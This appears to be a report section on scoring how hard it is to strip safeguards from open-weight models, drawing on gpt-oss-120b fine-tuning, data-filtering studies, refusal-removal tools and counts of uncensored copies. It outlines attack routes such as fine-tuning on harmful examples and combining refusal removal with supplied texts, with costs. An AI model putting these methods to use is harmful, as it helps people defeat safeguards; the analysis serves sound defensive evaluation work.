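Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large compute budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". They also assumed the attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer questions using a web browser. The training data included public question sets, internal datasets, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

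The threshold for success was OpenAI's "High" capability level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that lets them create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", so o3 was the model used for comparison.

| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
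| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | Within noise of all three models tested |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols from PhD scientists | Worse | Clearly better |

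On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds.

The hacking results were weaker. Fine-tuning improved the score on professional-level puzzles by no more than chance could explain. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

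OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and said that the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The abstract of the conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, omits the remark about the decision and instead states a belief that the "net new harm" is limited.

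### Why gpt-oss gets no score

No attack reached the High level, so there is no successful attack to rate for the inability claim. A rater can still estimate points for the failed attempt, but the paper omits most of the figures needed. *Deep Ignorance* notes that that paper does not give the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

| Factor | General table | Illustrative table | Evidence |
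|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 0 to 13 | Not disclosed |
| Skill | Multiple experts: 8 | Adapter or inventor: 6 to 8 | Guess. OpenAI used its most effective internal methods and data from biology experts. |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | None needed: 0 | Guess. The team worked with OpenAI's own training system, which an outsider would have to replace. |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | No such factor | The attacker has a copy. |
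| Equipment or compute | Bespoke: 7 | 1 to 11 | Guess. The seven-figure budget is an example, and the paper doesn't say what OpenAI spent. |
| Data | No such factor | From a practitioner: 8 | Guess, based on the internal datasets |
| Total | 15 to 34 | 15 to 40 | |

Both ranges run from Moderate to Beyond High, but different facts would narrow them. On the general table, the rating depends on how long the work took. One month gives 19 points (Moderate) and three months give 25 (Beyond High). On the illustrative table, compute matters more. At $2.74 an hour, $1m buys about 365,000 H100-hours, which is well into the top compute level. If OpenAI spent that much, the total is at least 25 however long the work took.

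OpenAI also left at least one plausible attack untried. Wallace and colleagues say adding back the documents they filtered out might have produced further gains, but they doubt it would be an easy improvement. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

A different threshold would produce a score. If the claim were that gpt-oss can't beat the best other open-weight model on TroubleshootingBench, the lowest-scoring successful attack would be to download the released model, which already beat it without modification. That attack scores 0 points. OpenAI could object that the other models had no browser and no extra training, but a rater has to apply the claim as written.

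The results also suggest that expensive training added little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. An attacker with a modest budget might get most of the benefit that these tests can measure.

### Comparing the three releases

| Release | Claim | General table | Illustrative table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Keeps refusing harmful requests | 3, or 0 with an uploaded copy | 3, or 0 with an uploaded copy |
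| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | Doesn't regain the filtered biology, without documents | 4 if the long fine-tuning succeeded, otherwise 7 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stays below OpenAI's High level in biology | No successful attack; 15 to 34 points of effort failed | No successful attack; 15 to 40 points of effort failed |

The ratings put the first two releases on a common scale, which the studies don't. *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant as earlier defences, measured in fine-tuning steps. In attack potential points, the filtered model is only slightly harder to modify than one with ordinary refusal training. Both are in the Basic band, so both would fail every Common Criteria level of vulnerability assessment.

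The comparison with gpt-oss is much weaker, and several missing facts stand in the way.

| Missing fact | Which study | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that people worked | All three | Up to 19 points on the general table and 13 on the illustrative one |
| GPU-hours used | gpt-oss | Up to 10 points on the illustrative table |
| Scores after the long attack, as numbers | *Deep Ignorance* | Whether the attack counts as a success |
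| Unsuccessful runs | gpt-oss | Compute and time, by an unknown amount |
| Results on a shared test | All three | Whether "success" means a similar degree of harm |

A shared test would be hard to arrange after the fact. WMDP-Bio is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI used the benchmark's biology questions to train the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so a high score from that model would prove little.

The two tables rank Llama and the filtered model in the same order, but the lowest-scoring attack on the filtered model can differ between them. The long fine-tuning run scores 4 points on the general table and 13 on the illustrative one, while the rewriting attack scores 7 on both. If a rater rejected the rewriting attack because WMDP-Bio is too easy to game, but accepted that the long run succeeded, the model would fail every level on the general table and meet AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 on the illustrative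 one. That difference would be entirely due to the 8 points for a collection of papers that researchers have to apply for.

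## Where a single score misleads and what to publish with it

The annex that contains the attack potential points describes its table as a guide and states that nobody has proved the values mathematically. The points therefore can't show that the filtered biology model, which scored 7, is more than twice as hard to modify as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 3.

### Adding points on ordered scales

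Most of the factors have ordered levels but no unit. An expert knows more than a proficient person, who knows more than a layman, but the definitions don't make the two steps equal. The table gives each step 3 points and adds them to the points for months of work. A committee chose these point values, and another might have chosen different ones.

The general table gives 10 points both to a layman who modifies a model in three months with standard equipment and to an expert who does the same in one day with specialised equipment. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reproduces the car industry's version of the table, which scores the two attacks far apart. The smartcard table ranks them in the opposite order from the car industry's.

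| Table | Layman, three months, standard equipment | Expert, one day, specialised equipment |
|---|---|---|
| General Common Criteria | 10 | 10 |
| Car industry | 17 | 10 |
| Smartcards, identification only | 6 | 9 |

A reader who sees only a score of "10" can't tell whether the attack needs three months of a layman's spare evenings or an expert with specialised machines. For a released model, the layman's attack is probably the more worrying one, because far more people have the evenings than have the skill and machines.

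Points can't distort every comparison. If one attack needs no more than another on every factor, it can't score higher, whatever the values in the table. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* calls this dominance, provided that the easier attack also causes at least the same damage. For released models, where only time, expertise and equipment usually vary, we can count how often it settles the order. The general table has 10 levels of time, 4 of expertise and 4 of equipment, which make 160 combinations and 12,720 pairs. The number of pairs in which one attack needs no more on any factor and less on at least one is

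$$(55 \times 10 \times 10) - 160 = 5340,$$

or 42% of them. In the other 58%, the order depends entirely on the points. The share is probably smaller among real attacks, because skill and equipment tend to rise together.

Adding points also assumes that each factor counts the same regardless of the others. A second month of work adds 3 points for both a layman and an expert, even though the layman may have run out of ideas after a week.

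The points are a convention, much like the pass mark in an exam. They can work if all raters use the same ones and try them on familiar cases first, which is a reason not to let each rater adjust them. *PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the fixed weights in the car standard because analysts can't tune them, and warns that the results can mislead. But adjusting the scheme makes scores harder to compare. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020), which rates attacks on a method of sharing encryption keys through quantum physics, drops elapsed time because it found no meaningful way to define it for that technology. That may be the right decision, but the resulting four-factor totals can't be compared with ordinary ones. A table for model modifiers should change only in dated versions that all raters adopt together.

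### Factors that stand in for one another

The score can fall when an attacker uses more specialised equipment, because the time saved can remove more points than the equipment adds. An expert who runs a training job for two months on standard equipment scores 13 points, with 6 for expertise and 7 for time. The same expert scores 11 by finishing the job in a week on specialised equipment, with 6 for expertise, 1 for time and 4 for equipment.

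If the slow version uses one GPU, it takes about 1,440 GPU-hours. Nine GPUs can do the same work in a week. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the rental costs about $3,950 either way, so the two scores describe the same attack.

Under Common Criteria, the evaluator records the combination with the fewest points, here 11. That settles which score to publish only if the evaluator thinks of the faster version. Missing it would be harmless here because 11 and 13 are both Enhanced-Basic. But if the job took three months on one GPU, the slow version would score 16 and the model would appear to meet AVA_VAN.3. Thirteen rented GPUs would finish the same job in a week for about $5,900. The score would then be 11, and the model would fail.

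An evaluator can catch this by rescoring every long attack as if it had to finish in a week, and then in a day. The illustrative table counts GPU-hours instead, so both versions of the two-month job score 11 if the expert's own work takes a week. That total is made up of 6 for an adapter's skill, 4 for compute and 1 for time.

Factors can also change together. After somebody publishes an attack, later attackers need less time and often less skill. Lowering both scores isn't double counting if both requirements have fallen, but a single wrong assumption about what is public changes two rows of the table.

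### How far evaluators agree

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows how much such assumptions matter. One example is an electromagnetic pulse that makes a car's control unit accept forged software.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Access | Total | Feasibility in the car standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to find the attack, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
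| Follower who owns the car or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who has to reach someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The same hardware gets all four possible ratings. Every modifier has unlimited access to a released model, so the first two rows apply but the last two don't.

There is little direct evidence about disagreement between evaluators. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites Greiner and colleagues, who wrote from a car supplier's point of view that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality. They said analysts understand one factor, window of opportunity, very differently. This disagreement matters less for released weights, where access is always unrestricted. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* proposes rules to make ratings more consistent but doesn't measure whether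 independent analysts who follow them agree.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, gives some indirect evidence that evaluators disagree. They tried to estimate attack potential from CVSS, a widely used score for the severity of software flaws. They chose 20 flaws that one evaluator had found, because different evaluators might have interpreted the factors differently. Each of their two formulas matched the attack potential band for 12 of the 20. This tests the formulas and not a second evaluator, so it doesn't show how often two people would disagree. But the choice to use one evaluator's flaws suggests that people inside a certification agency expect disagreement. They also ask for a user guide to make evaluators' judgements more consistent.

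Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) publishes such a guide for ordinary products, which explains attack potential through attack scenarios. The smartcard groups go further, with shared catalogues and reference ratings. Raters of modified models could start with ten or twenty published attacks and agree on a level for each factor in each attack, with reasons.

A trial between laboratories would then be necessary. Each would receive the same attack logs and set the factor levels without seeing the others' work. The organisers should report agreement for each factor as well as for the band, since two raters can reach the same total from different factor levels.

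Raw agreement can flatter the raters if most attacks are easy. Suppose two laboratories each put 70% of attacks in the Basic band and 10% in each of the next three. Even if they assigned the bands at random in those proportions, they would agree on

$$0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$$

of attacks. If they actually agree on 80%, a common measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, gives

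$$\frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58.$$

Agreement between laboratories would still not show that the points are right, because they could all apply a bad table consistently. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) describes a useful design for testing the points. Thirty-nine security experts selected by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, ranked attacks by comparing them directly and also rated, from 0 to 100, how hard it was to get past individual security components. Organisers of a trial for modified models could ask experienced modifiers which of two attacks is harder, without showing them the table, and check whether the points give the same order.

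### Band edges and false precision

A product fails at AVA_VAN.3 if an attack on it is worth 13 points, but passes if the attack is worth 14. When a flaw's score is above the level the vendor claimed, the vendor can leave the flaw in place. Ruiz Gualda (2009), an evaluator, marks this outcome as "Security of the product not improved" in his slides, *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*. One extra point in the rating can therefore decide whether the vendor has to fix a flaw.

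The Enhanced-Basic band covers only the four totals from 10 to 13. The general table adds 3 points for an expert instead of a proficient attacker, or for two months instead of one. Adding 3 points moves three of those four totals into Moderate, and subtracting 3 moves three of them into Basic. Two reasonable raters can therefore easily disagree about a model near this band. For example, a rater who assumes a proficient attacker working for a month with specialised equipment gets 11, while one who assumes an expert working for two months with the same equipment gets 17, which is Moderate.

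Intermediate values make the jumps between levels smaller, but they also give the rater more freedom to choose a total on the preferred side of a threshold. It would be better to publish the lowest and highest totals the evidence allows and say which uncertain factor causes the spread. If the range crosses the threshold in the developer's claim, the developer shouldn't advertise the higher rating.

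*Automotive Hardware Attacks* has a similar rule. Until the required evidence exists, it gives no credit for a chip's own resistance and rates the attack as if somebody were repeating a known one. The evidence must be documented or demonstrated, depending on the possible damage and on how far a successful attack would spread. A description of a protection gets no credit, because the protection may be weak. A rater could treat models the same way. A developer's account of its data filter wouldn't raise the score, but results from attacks on the finished model could.

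Equal differences in points don't represent equal differences in effort. In the illustrative table, the first point for compute covers the range from 10 to 720 H100-hours, and the next three cover 720 to 5,760. Averaging the totals of several attacks is therefore meaningless, and a rise in score from 10 to 12 doesn't mean that a defence made a model 20% harder to modify. The total is useful only for comparison with a stated limit.

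### Weak attacks in combination

A laboratory can rate every attack correctly and still overrate the model, which is why the annex warns about weaknesses in combination.

The parts of a combined attack on a released model can each score very few points. Suppose a filtered model also refuses dangerous questions. Removing the refusals with a public recipe scores 3 points, but the answers are poor because the model never learned the subject. Supplying a textbook scores 0, but the model still refuses. Neither attack succeeds alone, but the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that the two might succeed together. The combined attack still scores only 3, because the textbook adds no points.

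Evaluators can account for combined attacks by scoring the whole attack path and including pairs of attacks in the test plan. The nine attacks in the TamperBench toolkit make 36 pairs. Testing each pair with 40 settings takes 1,440 runs, or about 1,700 H100-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model at the earlier estimate of 1.2 hours a run. That costs about $4,700, which is affordable for one small model, but the cost grows with model size, and combinations of three attacks would add 84 more cases.

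Somebody also has to think of the right combination. Ruiz Gualda argues that a laboratory, with its limited resources, can hardly compete with outside attackers who have free access to a product and knowledge of it. Released weights are an extreme case of this, so rating errors will tend to make models look more resistant than they are.

A shared catalogue of every successful combination would reduce the problem. Vendors, certification bodies and laboratories could maintain it jointly, and laboratories could try each combination on the next release. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) reports that the same three groups jointly maintain the rating procedure for secure hardware.

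### What "Moderate" leaves out

A "Moderate" rating describes the effort an attack takes, though it sounds like a measure of danger. Malacario and colleagues point out that Common Criteria doesn't consider levels of risk or the impact of a successful attack. In effect, it assumes the worst impact every time. An attack that makes a small model write insults can get the same score as one that makes a large model help design a weapon.

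The word doesn't describe likelihood either, because the points leave out how many people want to modify the model and how badly they want to.

A total of 21 means "High" attack potential in Common Criteria but "low" attack feasibility in the car standard. Attack potential is how much the attacker needs, and attack feasibility is how easily the attack can happen, so someone who knows only one of these standards could take a rating to mean the opposite.

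Some methods do try to score risk. *FRAME* combines the feasibility of each attack on a machine-learning system, its possible impact and success rates from earlier research into one risk score, then ranks the attacks. It reports that the results agreed well with experts' analysis in tests on six applications. This suits a company that has to decide which of its own systems to protect first. The developer of a released model doesn't know who will download it or where they will use it, and so would have to guess most of the inputs about the setting.

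The developer should therefore publish the rating as "needs Moderate attack potential", never just "Moderate", and describe the harm separately. A developer that has an estimate of likelihood should give the reasons for it and keep it out of the total.

### Alternatives to a total

A rater could publish the factor levels without adding them up. *RMF* found that a single value couldn't represent the attacker's effort in attacks on machine-learning models, and it leaves readers to interpret four values individually. Zhang also keeps an attacker's six attributes separate, though his profiles describe people, not attacks.

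The list of levels shows which earlier results depend on how many points each level gets. Removing Llama's refusals needs no more time, skill, compute or data than either of the fine-tuning attacks on the filtered biology model. So if the estimated levels are right, any table that gives more points to higher levels will rate Llama as no harder to modify. The order of the two attacks on the filtered model does depend on the points, because the long fine-tuning run needs restricted data and more compute, while rewriting the weights needs more skill.

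Dollar costs are easy to understand and can properly be added. They also remove the odd result for the two-month training job, which costs the same at either speed. But they compare the layman and the expert badly, because the result depends mostly on how the layman's time is valued. At 180 hours a month and an assumed $20 an hour, the layman's three months cost $10,800, or nothing if the work is a hobby. If the expert earns $100 an hour and rents 240 GPUs for the day, the attack costs about $16,600.

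A curve of success against effort shows how an attacker's success changes with more effort. Readers can choose their own threshold for success, which a single total doesn't allow. However, the curve needs many runs and covers only one kind of effort at a time. Two models' curves may also cross, so that one model is harder to modify at low effort and the other at high effort.

| What the rater publishes | What it keeps | What it loses |
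|---|---|---|
| Total points | A quick comparison with the limit in a claim, with skill and data included | Which factors made the attack hard; the order can depend on the choice of points |
| List of factor levels | Every requirement, and any order that holds whatever the points are | A ranking whenever each attack needs more of something |
| Cost in dollars | A familiar unit that adds up | Skill, free time and data without a market price; stability when rental prices change |
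| Curve of success against effort | Sudden collapses, and the result at any threshold | A simple ranking, and kinds of effort that the tester didn't vary |

A buyer or regulator who needs a yes or no will probably still want the total. The list of levels should always accompany it, because it takes only a few lines and lets anyone recalculate the score with another table. Published arithmetic does contain mistakes. For instance, Malacario and colleagues list 11 as the highest value for expertise, but the highest in the manual is 8. Adding the cost takes only slightly more work. The curve takes more, and is most valuable when the claim is based on failed attacks.

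### A one-page reporting form

Developers usually publish a model card with a release, and Zhang describes these cards as the main way they disclose a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A rating could be one page of the card. The form below uses the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as its example, with an invented threshold of 0.60.

| Entry | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | Anyone who downloads it |
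| Claim, fixed before testing | Average harm score stays below 0.60. The modified copy may lose up to 10% on a general knowledge test. | A public registry |
| Harm covered | Compliance with harmful requests. The test doesn't show whether the answers would help someone do serious damage. | A specialist in the harm |
| Cheapest successful attack | Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, which gives a harm score of 0.83 | Anyone who can run a training program |
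| Factor levels and evidence | Compute: up to 10 H100-hours (calculated). Skill: recipe user (judged). Data: ready-made (documented). Working time: up to one day (guessed). Undisclosed details: none needed (demonstrated). | A second laboratory that works from the log |
| Total | 3 points on the illustrative table, October 2026 version; needs Basic attack potential | Anyone who can add |
| Range | 3 to 7, depending on whether the work takes a day or a month | A second laboratory |
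| Cost | About $1.60 for 40 runs at $2.74 an H100-hour, without wages | Anyone with a dated price source |
| Effort curve | Best harm score against H100-hours, with failed runs included | A second laboratory |
| Other attacks tried | Each attack and pair of attacks, with its budget, result and control | A second laboratory |
| Not tested | Whether an already modified copy is available, which would lower the score to 0 | Anyone with a search engine |
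| Rater | Laboratory, date, and who chose and paid it | The body that accredits the laboratory |

Outsiders can check far more of this form than they could for a smartcard, because they have the same model file as the laboratory. A graduate student with a rented GPU could repeat the main attack on refusals in an afternoon. The exact settings and data for attacks involving weapons should go only to a second laboratory or a government institute. Common Criteria already divides its documents this way. According to Patel, it publishes the security target and a certification report but not the laboratory's full technical report.

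Failed attacks are the hardest entries to verify. Patel gives the example of a device that rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recording shows that the connection closed but not why, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes. A failed fine-tuning run is equally ambiguous, since the defence may have held or the tester may have chosen bad settings. The second laboratory would need the logs and the result on an undefended control, and should rerun a few failures that it chooses.

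The entry for who chose and paid the laboratory matters because in Common Criteria the vendor does both. Patel cites economists who blame this for a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good evaluations from bad ones. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the second laboratory instead, and give it the attack log without the first laboratory's levels or total. If the two laboratories assign different bands, the developer should publish both.

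## Keeping a rating current after release

A rating can go out of date even if the model file never changes. The points depend on which tools, datasets and modified copies people can get on the day of the rating, and these usually become easier to get. Smartcard ratings age too, but an attacker normally has to work on each card. With a released model, one capable person can upload an altered version, and everyone else only needs to download it.

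### The first modifier, the repeater and the downloader

A rater should score three kinds of attacker separately: the first modifier, who has to find an attack that works; the repeater, who redoes the work from a paper or a published program; and the downloader, who uses a finished copy of the modified model. ENISA's split between identification and exploitation covers the first two but provides no separate score for the downloader.

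The rewriting attack on the filtered biology model is a good example if we assume it succeeded. The points come from the illustrative table, and the working times are guesses.

| Person | What they need | Points | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | An inventor's skill (8) and up to three months (10) | 18 | Moderate |
| Repeater with only the paper | An adapter's skill (6) and up to a week (1) | 7 | Basic |
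| Repeater with the program | A recipe user's skill (3) and up to a week (1) | 4 | Basic |
| Downloader | A finished copy | 0 | Basic |

A release decision should use the downloader's position, because the developer can't take the release back. The developer should ask whether it would publish the modified model itself. If so, the other two scores hardly matter. If not, it needs good reasons to think nobody will upload such a copy.

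One could object that the downloader always scores 0, so every model would look equally weak. But the first modifier's score still affects how likely the upload is, because fewer people can carry out a harder attack. Suppose $N$ people are able to modify the model and each uploads the result with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy appears is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

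If $q$ is 1%, the chance is about 10% with $N = 10$ capable people, 63% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000. Nobody knows $q$ or $N$ for a real model, but a high score helps only if it keeps $N$ very small.

Whether attackers upload a modified model also depends on which claim it disproves. Many hobbyists share models with refusals removed, but someone who has spent months restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology may have reasons to keep it private. So an inability claim may last longer than a safeguard-removal claim with the same score.

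### Modified copies in circulation

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count of models with their safeguards removed. It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed versions of such models that run more easily on ordinary computers.

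At least 1,055 accounts made the originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, with little overlap between the two groups. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three, which produced 936, has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's files remain elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

These figures are approximate. They count repositories, which may contain duplicate models, and a language model sorted the search results without a human check. They also omit models on other websites and private copies.

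The study doesn't test what the copies can do. It cites earlier work by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to such models, reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for one it commissioned. Both figures measure how often the models answer, not how good the answers are. The better evidence on ability is OpenAI's experiment, in which gpt-oss-120b stopped refusing requests and kept its scores on difficult science questions.

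A rater has to test the particular copy against the claim. The tests should include compressed versions, since many people will run those and compression may reduce ability. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the collection, so a copy is much more likely to exist for a small, popular model than for a very large one.

A score of 0 also doesn't reflect differences in convenience. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Of all these applications, 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. The number of applications began to grow in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before the largest rise in the number of modified models.

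### Tools that replace skill

That later rise followed the late 2025 release of Heretic, a free program that removes refusals with one command. According to 10a Labs, removing them had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals.

| | 22 months before Heretic | 4.5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| New original models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Accounts that had made at least one, by the end | About 640 | Over 1,055 |

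Heretic probably didn't cause the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the full 4.5 months, other methods produced about 155 models a month, still well above the earlier average. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, and production may already have been growing.

In the illustrative table, a program like Heretic lowers the skill an attack requires from an adapter's (6 points) to a recipe user's (3) or none (0). The band stays the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 3 with a public fine-tuning program. Heretic doesn't restore missing knowledge, so it does little against an inability claim unless the model has the knowledge and refuses to share it.

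### AI agents that run training jobs

An AI agent can write and run programs on its own, so it may supply skill that the attacker lacks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, meaning one without the training that turns it into an assistant, and ten hours on one H100 to improve its score on a single test. The best agent averaged 23.2% across four models and seven tests, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own finished models.

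Even the 23.2% overstates the value of the training, because the untrained models' score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Agents did much better on narrow tasks that are easy to measure. One trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Agents could also recover from failures. In one run, the agent's training job timed out, so it cut the dataset from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. Later it found and fixed a missing file. The ability to repair a broken recipe distinguishes an adapter from a recipe user. That run cost $4.62 in agent fees, plus at most about $30 for the GPU.

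Seven months later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much stronger result in *Athanor*. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 104 hours. The trained model scored 67.3 on a six-task suite and 48.2 on a second suite hidden from the agents. Alibaba's finished version scored 66.5 and 47.9. The whole campaign cost about $12,000.

The two studies' measurements of agent progress aren't directly comparable. The Athanor agents used 3,328 GPU-hours, compared with 10 in the other study, and they had starter code and a system that handled failed jobs and evaluation. Zhou and colleagues had also improved that system over earlier campaigns. Athanor may be best seen as a published tool as well as a measurement of agents.

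As a rough estimate of the effect on a rating, suppose an adapter needs a month to do a similar job alone, on GPUs comparable to H100s. The illustrative table gives 6 points for skill, 4 for time and 4 for compute, or 14 in total (Moderate). If a recipe user can set up the agents in a week, the total is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 (Basic). The agents' working time adds no points, because the time row counts only people's hours.

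None of these experiments involved removing safeguards or restoring dangerous knowledge. Removing refusals resembles the narrow, measurable tasks on which agents did best, but it already needs little skill. An inability claim depends more on the attacker's training data, which the agents handled poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents noticed problems with the format, length and difficulty of their training examples but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. A rater shouldn't lower the points for subject knowledge just because an agent can run the training.

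The choice of agent matters too. An attacker may prefer an agent that runs on their own machines, because a company that hosts one can refuse a request or close the account. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the best open-weight agent was GLM 5, which scored 13.9%. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which describes a system for the same kind of task, reports that smaller agent models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B performed poorly. Open-weight models have improved since then, so raters should repeat these tests rather than rely on the old scores.

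### Compute and newer models

Cheaper compute lowers an attack's cost but not its points, because compute is scored in GPU-hours. Rental prices, however, have risen during 2026. A more efficient training method would lower both the cost and the points.

Newer open-weight models can write training examples that an attacker once needed a specialist for. This could remove the 8 points for restricted data from the rating of the long fine-tuning attack on the filtered biology model.

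A newer model can also make it pointless to spend months modifying a well-protected older one, if the newer model is more capable and its refusals can be removed in an afternoon. The old model's points are then still correct, but they are no longer a good measure of the risk to the public. Modifiers do seem to follow what is available. Models from Chinese developers made up 1% of new uncensored production in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and 10a Labs attributes the increase to their wide availability.

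### How EU certificates age

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the certification body decides how long an EU Common Criteria certificate is valid, but needs a national authority's approval for any period longer than five years.

During that period, the certificate holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and publish a way for users and researchers to report them. When the holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the effect on the product. Where applicable, this includes a new attack potential calculation, which the holder compares with the AVA_VAN level on the certificate.

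If an attacker of the assumed strength could now exploit the flaw, the holder must propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate. It can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, which the national authority may extend to a year in total. The holder must tell buyers the reason for the suspension. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year.

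An unchanged product may need reassessment because the threats to it have changed. The laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, an amendment from December 2025, clarifies the possible outcomes. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

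The amendment also distinguishes minor changes to a product from major ones, which may weaken the assurance and require a new evaluation. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives examples of both. Reassessments use the scoring documents in force when they begin, so a renewed smartcard certificate may be based on a newer points table than the original.

### What carries over to released weights

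| EU measure | For a released model |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | Works, but five years is too long. |
| Monitoring | Works for public tools and copies. Private copies stay hidden. |
| Reassessment | Works well, since any laboratory can test the identical file. |
| Remedy | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one keeps circulating. |
| Notice to buyers | The developer doesn't know who has the model. |
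| Withdrawal | Removes the rating but not the model. |

Withdrawing a smartcard's certificate matters to its maker, which can no longer advertise the card as certified and may have customers who require a certificate. Withdrawing a model's rating doesn't deter someone who wants to misuse the model.

Six months would be a more sensible expiry period. The top agent score in PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% to 23.2% between models released about five months apart. Even six months may be too long after a major release, so some events should trigger a new rating immediately.

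| Event | What the rater does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uploads a modified copy | Tests the copy against the claim | The total falls to 0 if the copy passes |
| Somebody publishes a new tool or attack | Runs it on the model | Any factor, but most often skill and time |
| A stronger AI agent appears | Has a less skilled person repeat the attack with it | Skill and time |
| Missing data becomes public, or an open model can write it | Checks the quality and rescores | Data |
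| Secret training details leak | Rescores | Undisclosed details |
| A clearly better open-weight model appears | Updates the baseline | The threshold for success |
| The points table changes | Rescores from the original log | The total |

The developer shouldn't be the only one who can request a new rating, because a worse rating doesn't benefit the developer. Anyone with evidence of one of these events could submit it to the registry that holds the claim.

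If the model file and the scoring table stay the same, new events will nearly always lower the score, since tools and copies rarely disappear. A developer can allow for this before release by requiring a margin above the limit. A tool that lets someone follow a recipe for an attack that used to require adapting one removes 3 points, and cutting a month's work to a week removes 3 more. A model that clears its limit by only a point or two may therefore not keep its rating for long.

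### What a developer can do with a worse rating

The developer should first correct the model card, giving the date and reason for the change, so that companies building on the model can add their own protections. It can also stop distributing the model. Casper and colleagues note that this can make a model much less accessible, though existing copies remain usable.

Asking websites to remove modified copies may help a little. 10a Labs argues that targeting the few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than targeting the many original makers. But those repackagers handle many models, and takedowns don't remove files people have already saved.

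The developer has more control over its next release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which the developer offers limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and changes its plans before publishing the weights. If the old model's rating has worsened, the developer has good reason to extend the limited-access stage and to rerun the attack that worsened the rating on the new model before deciding whether to publish.
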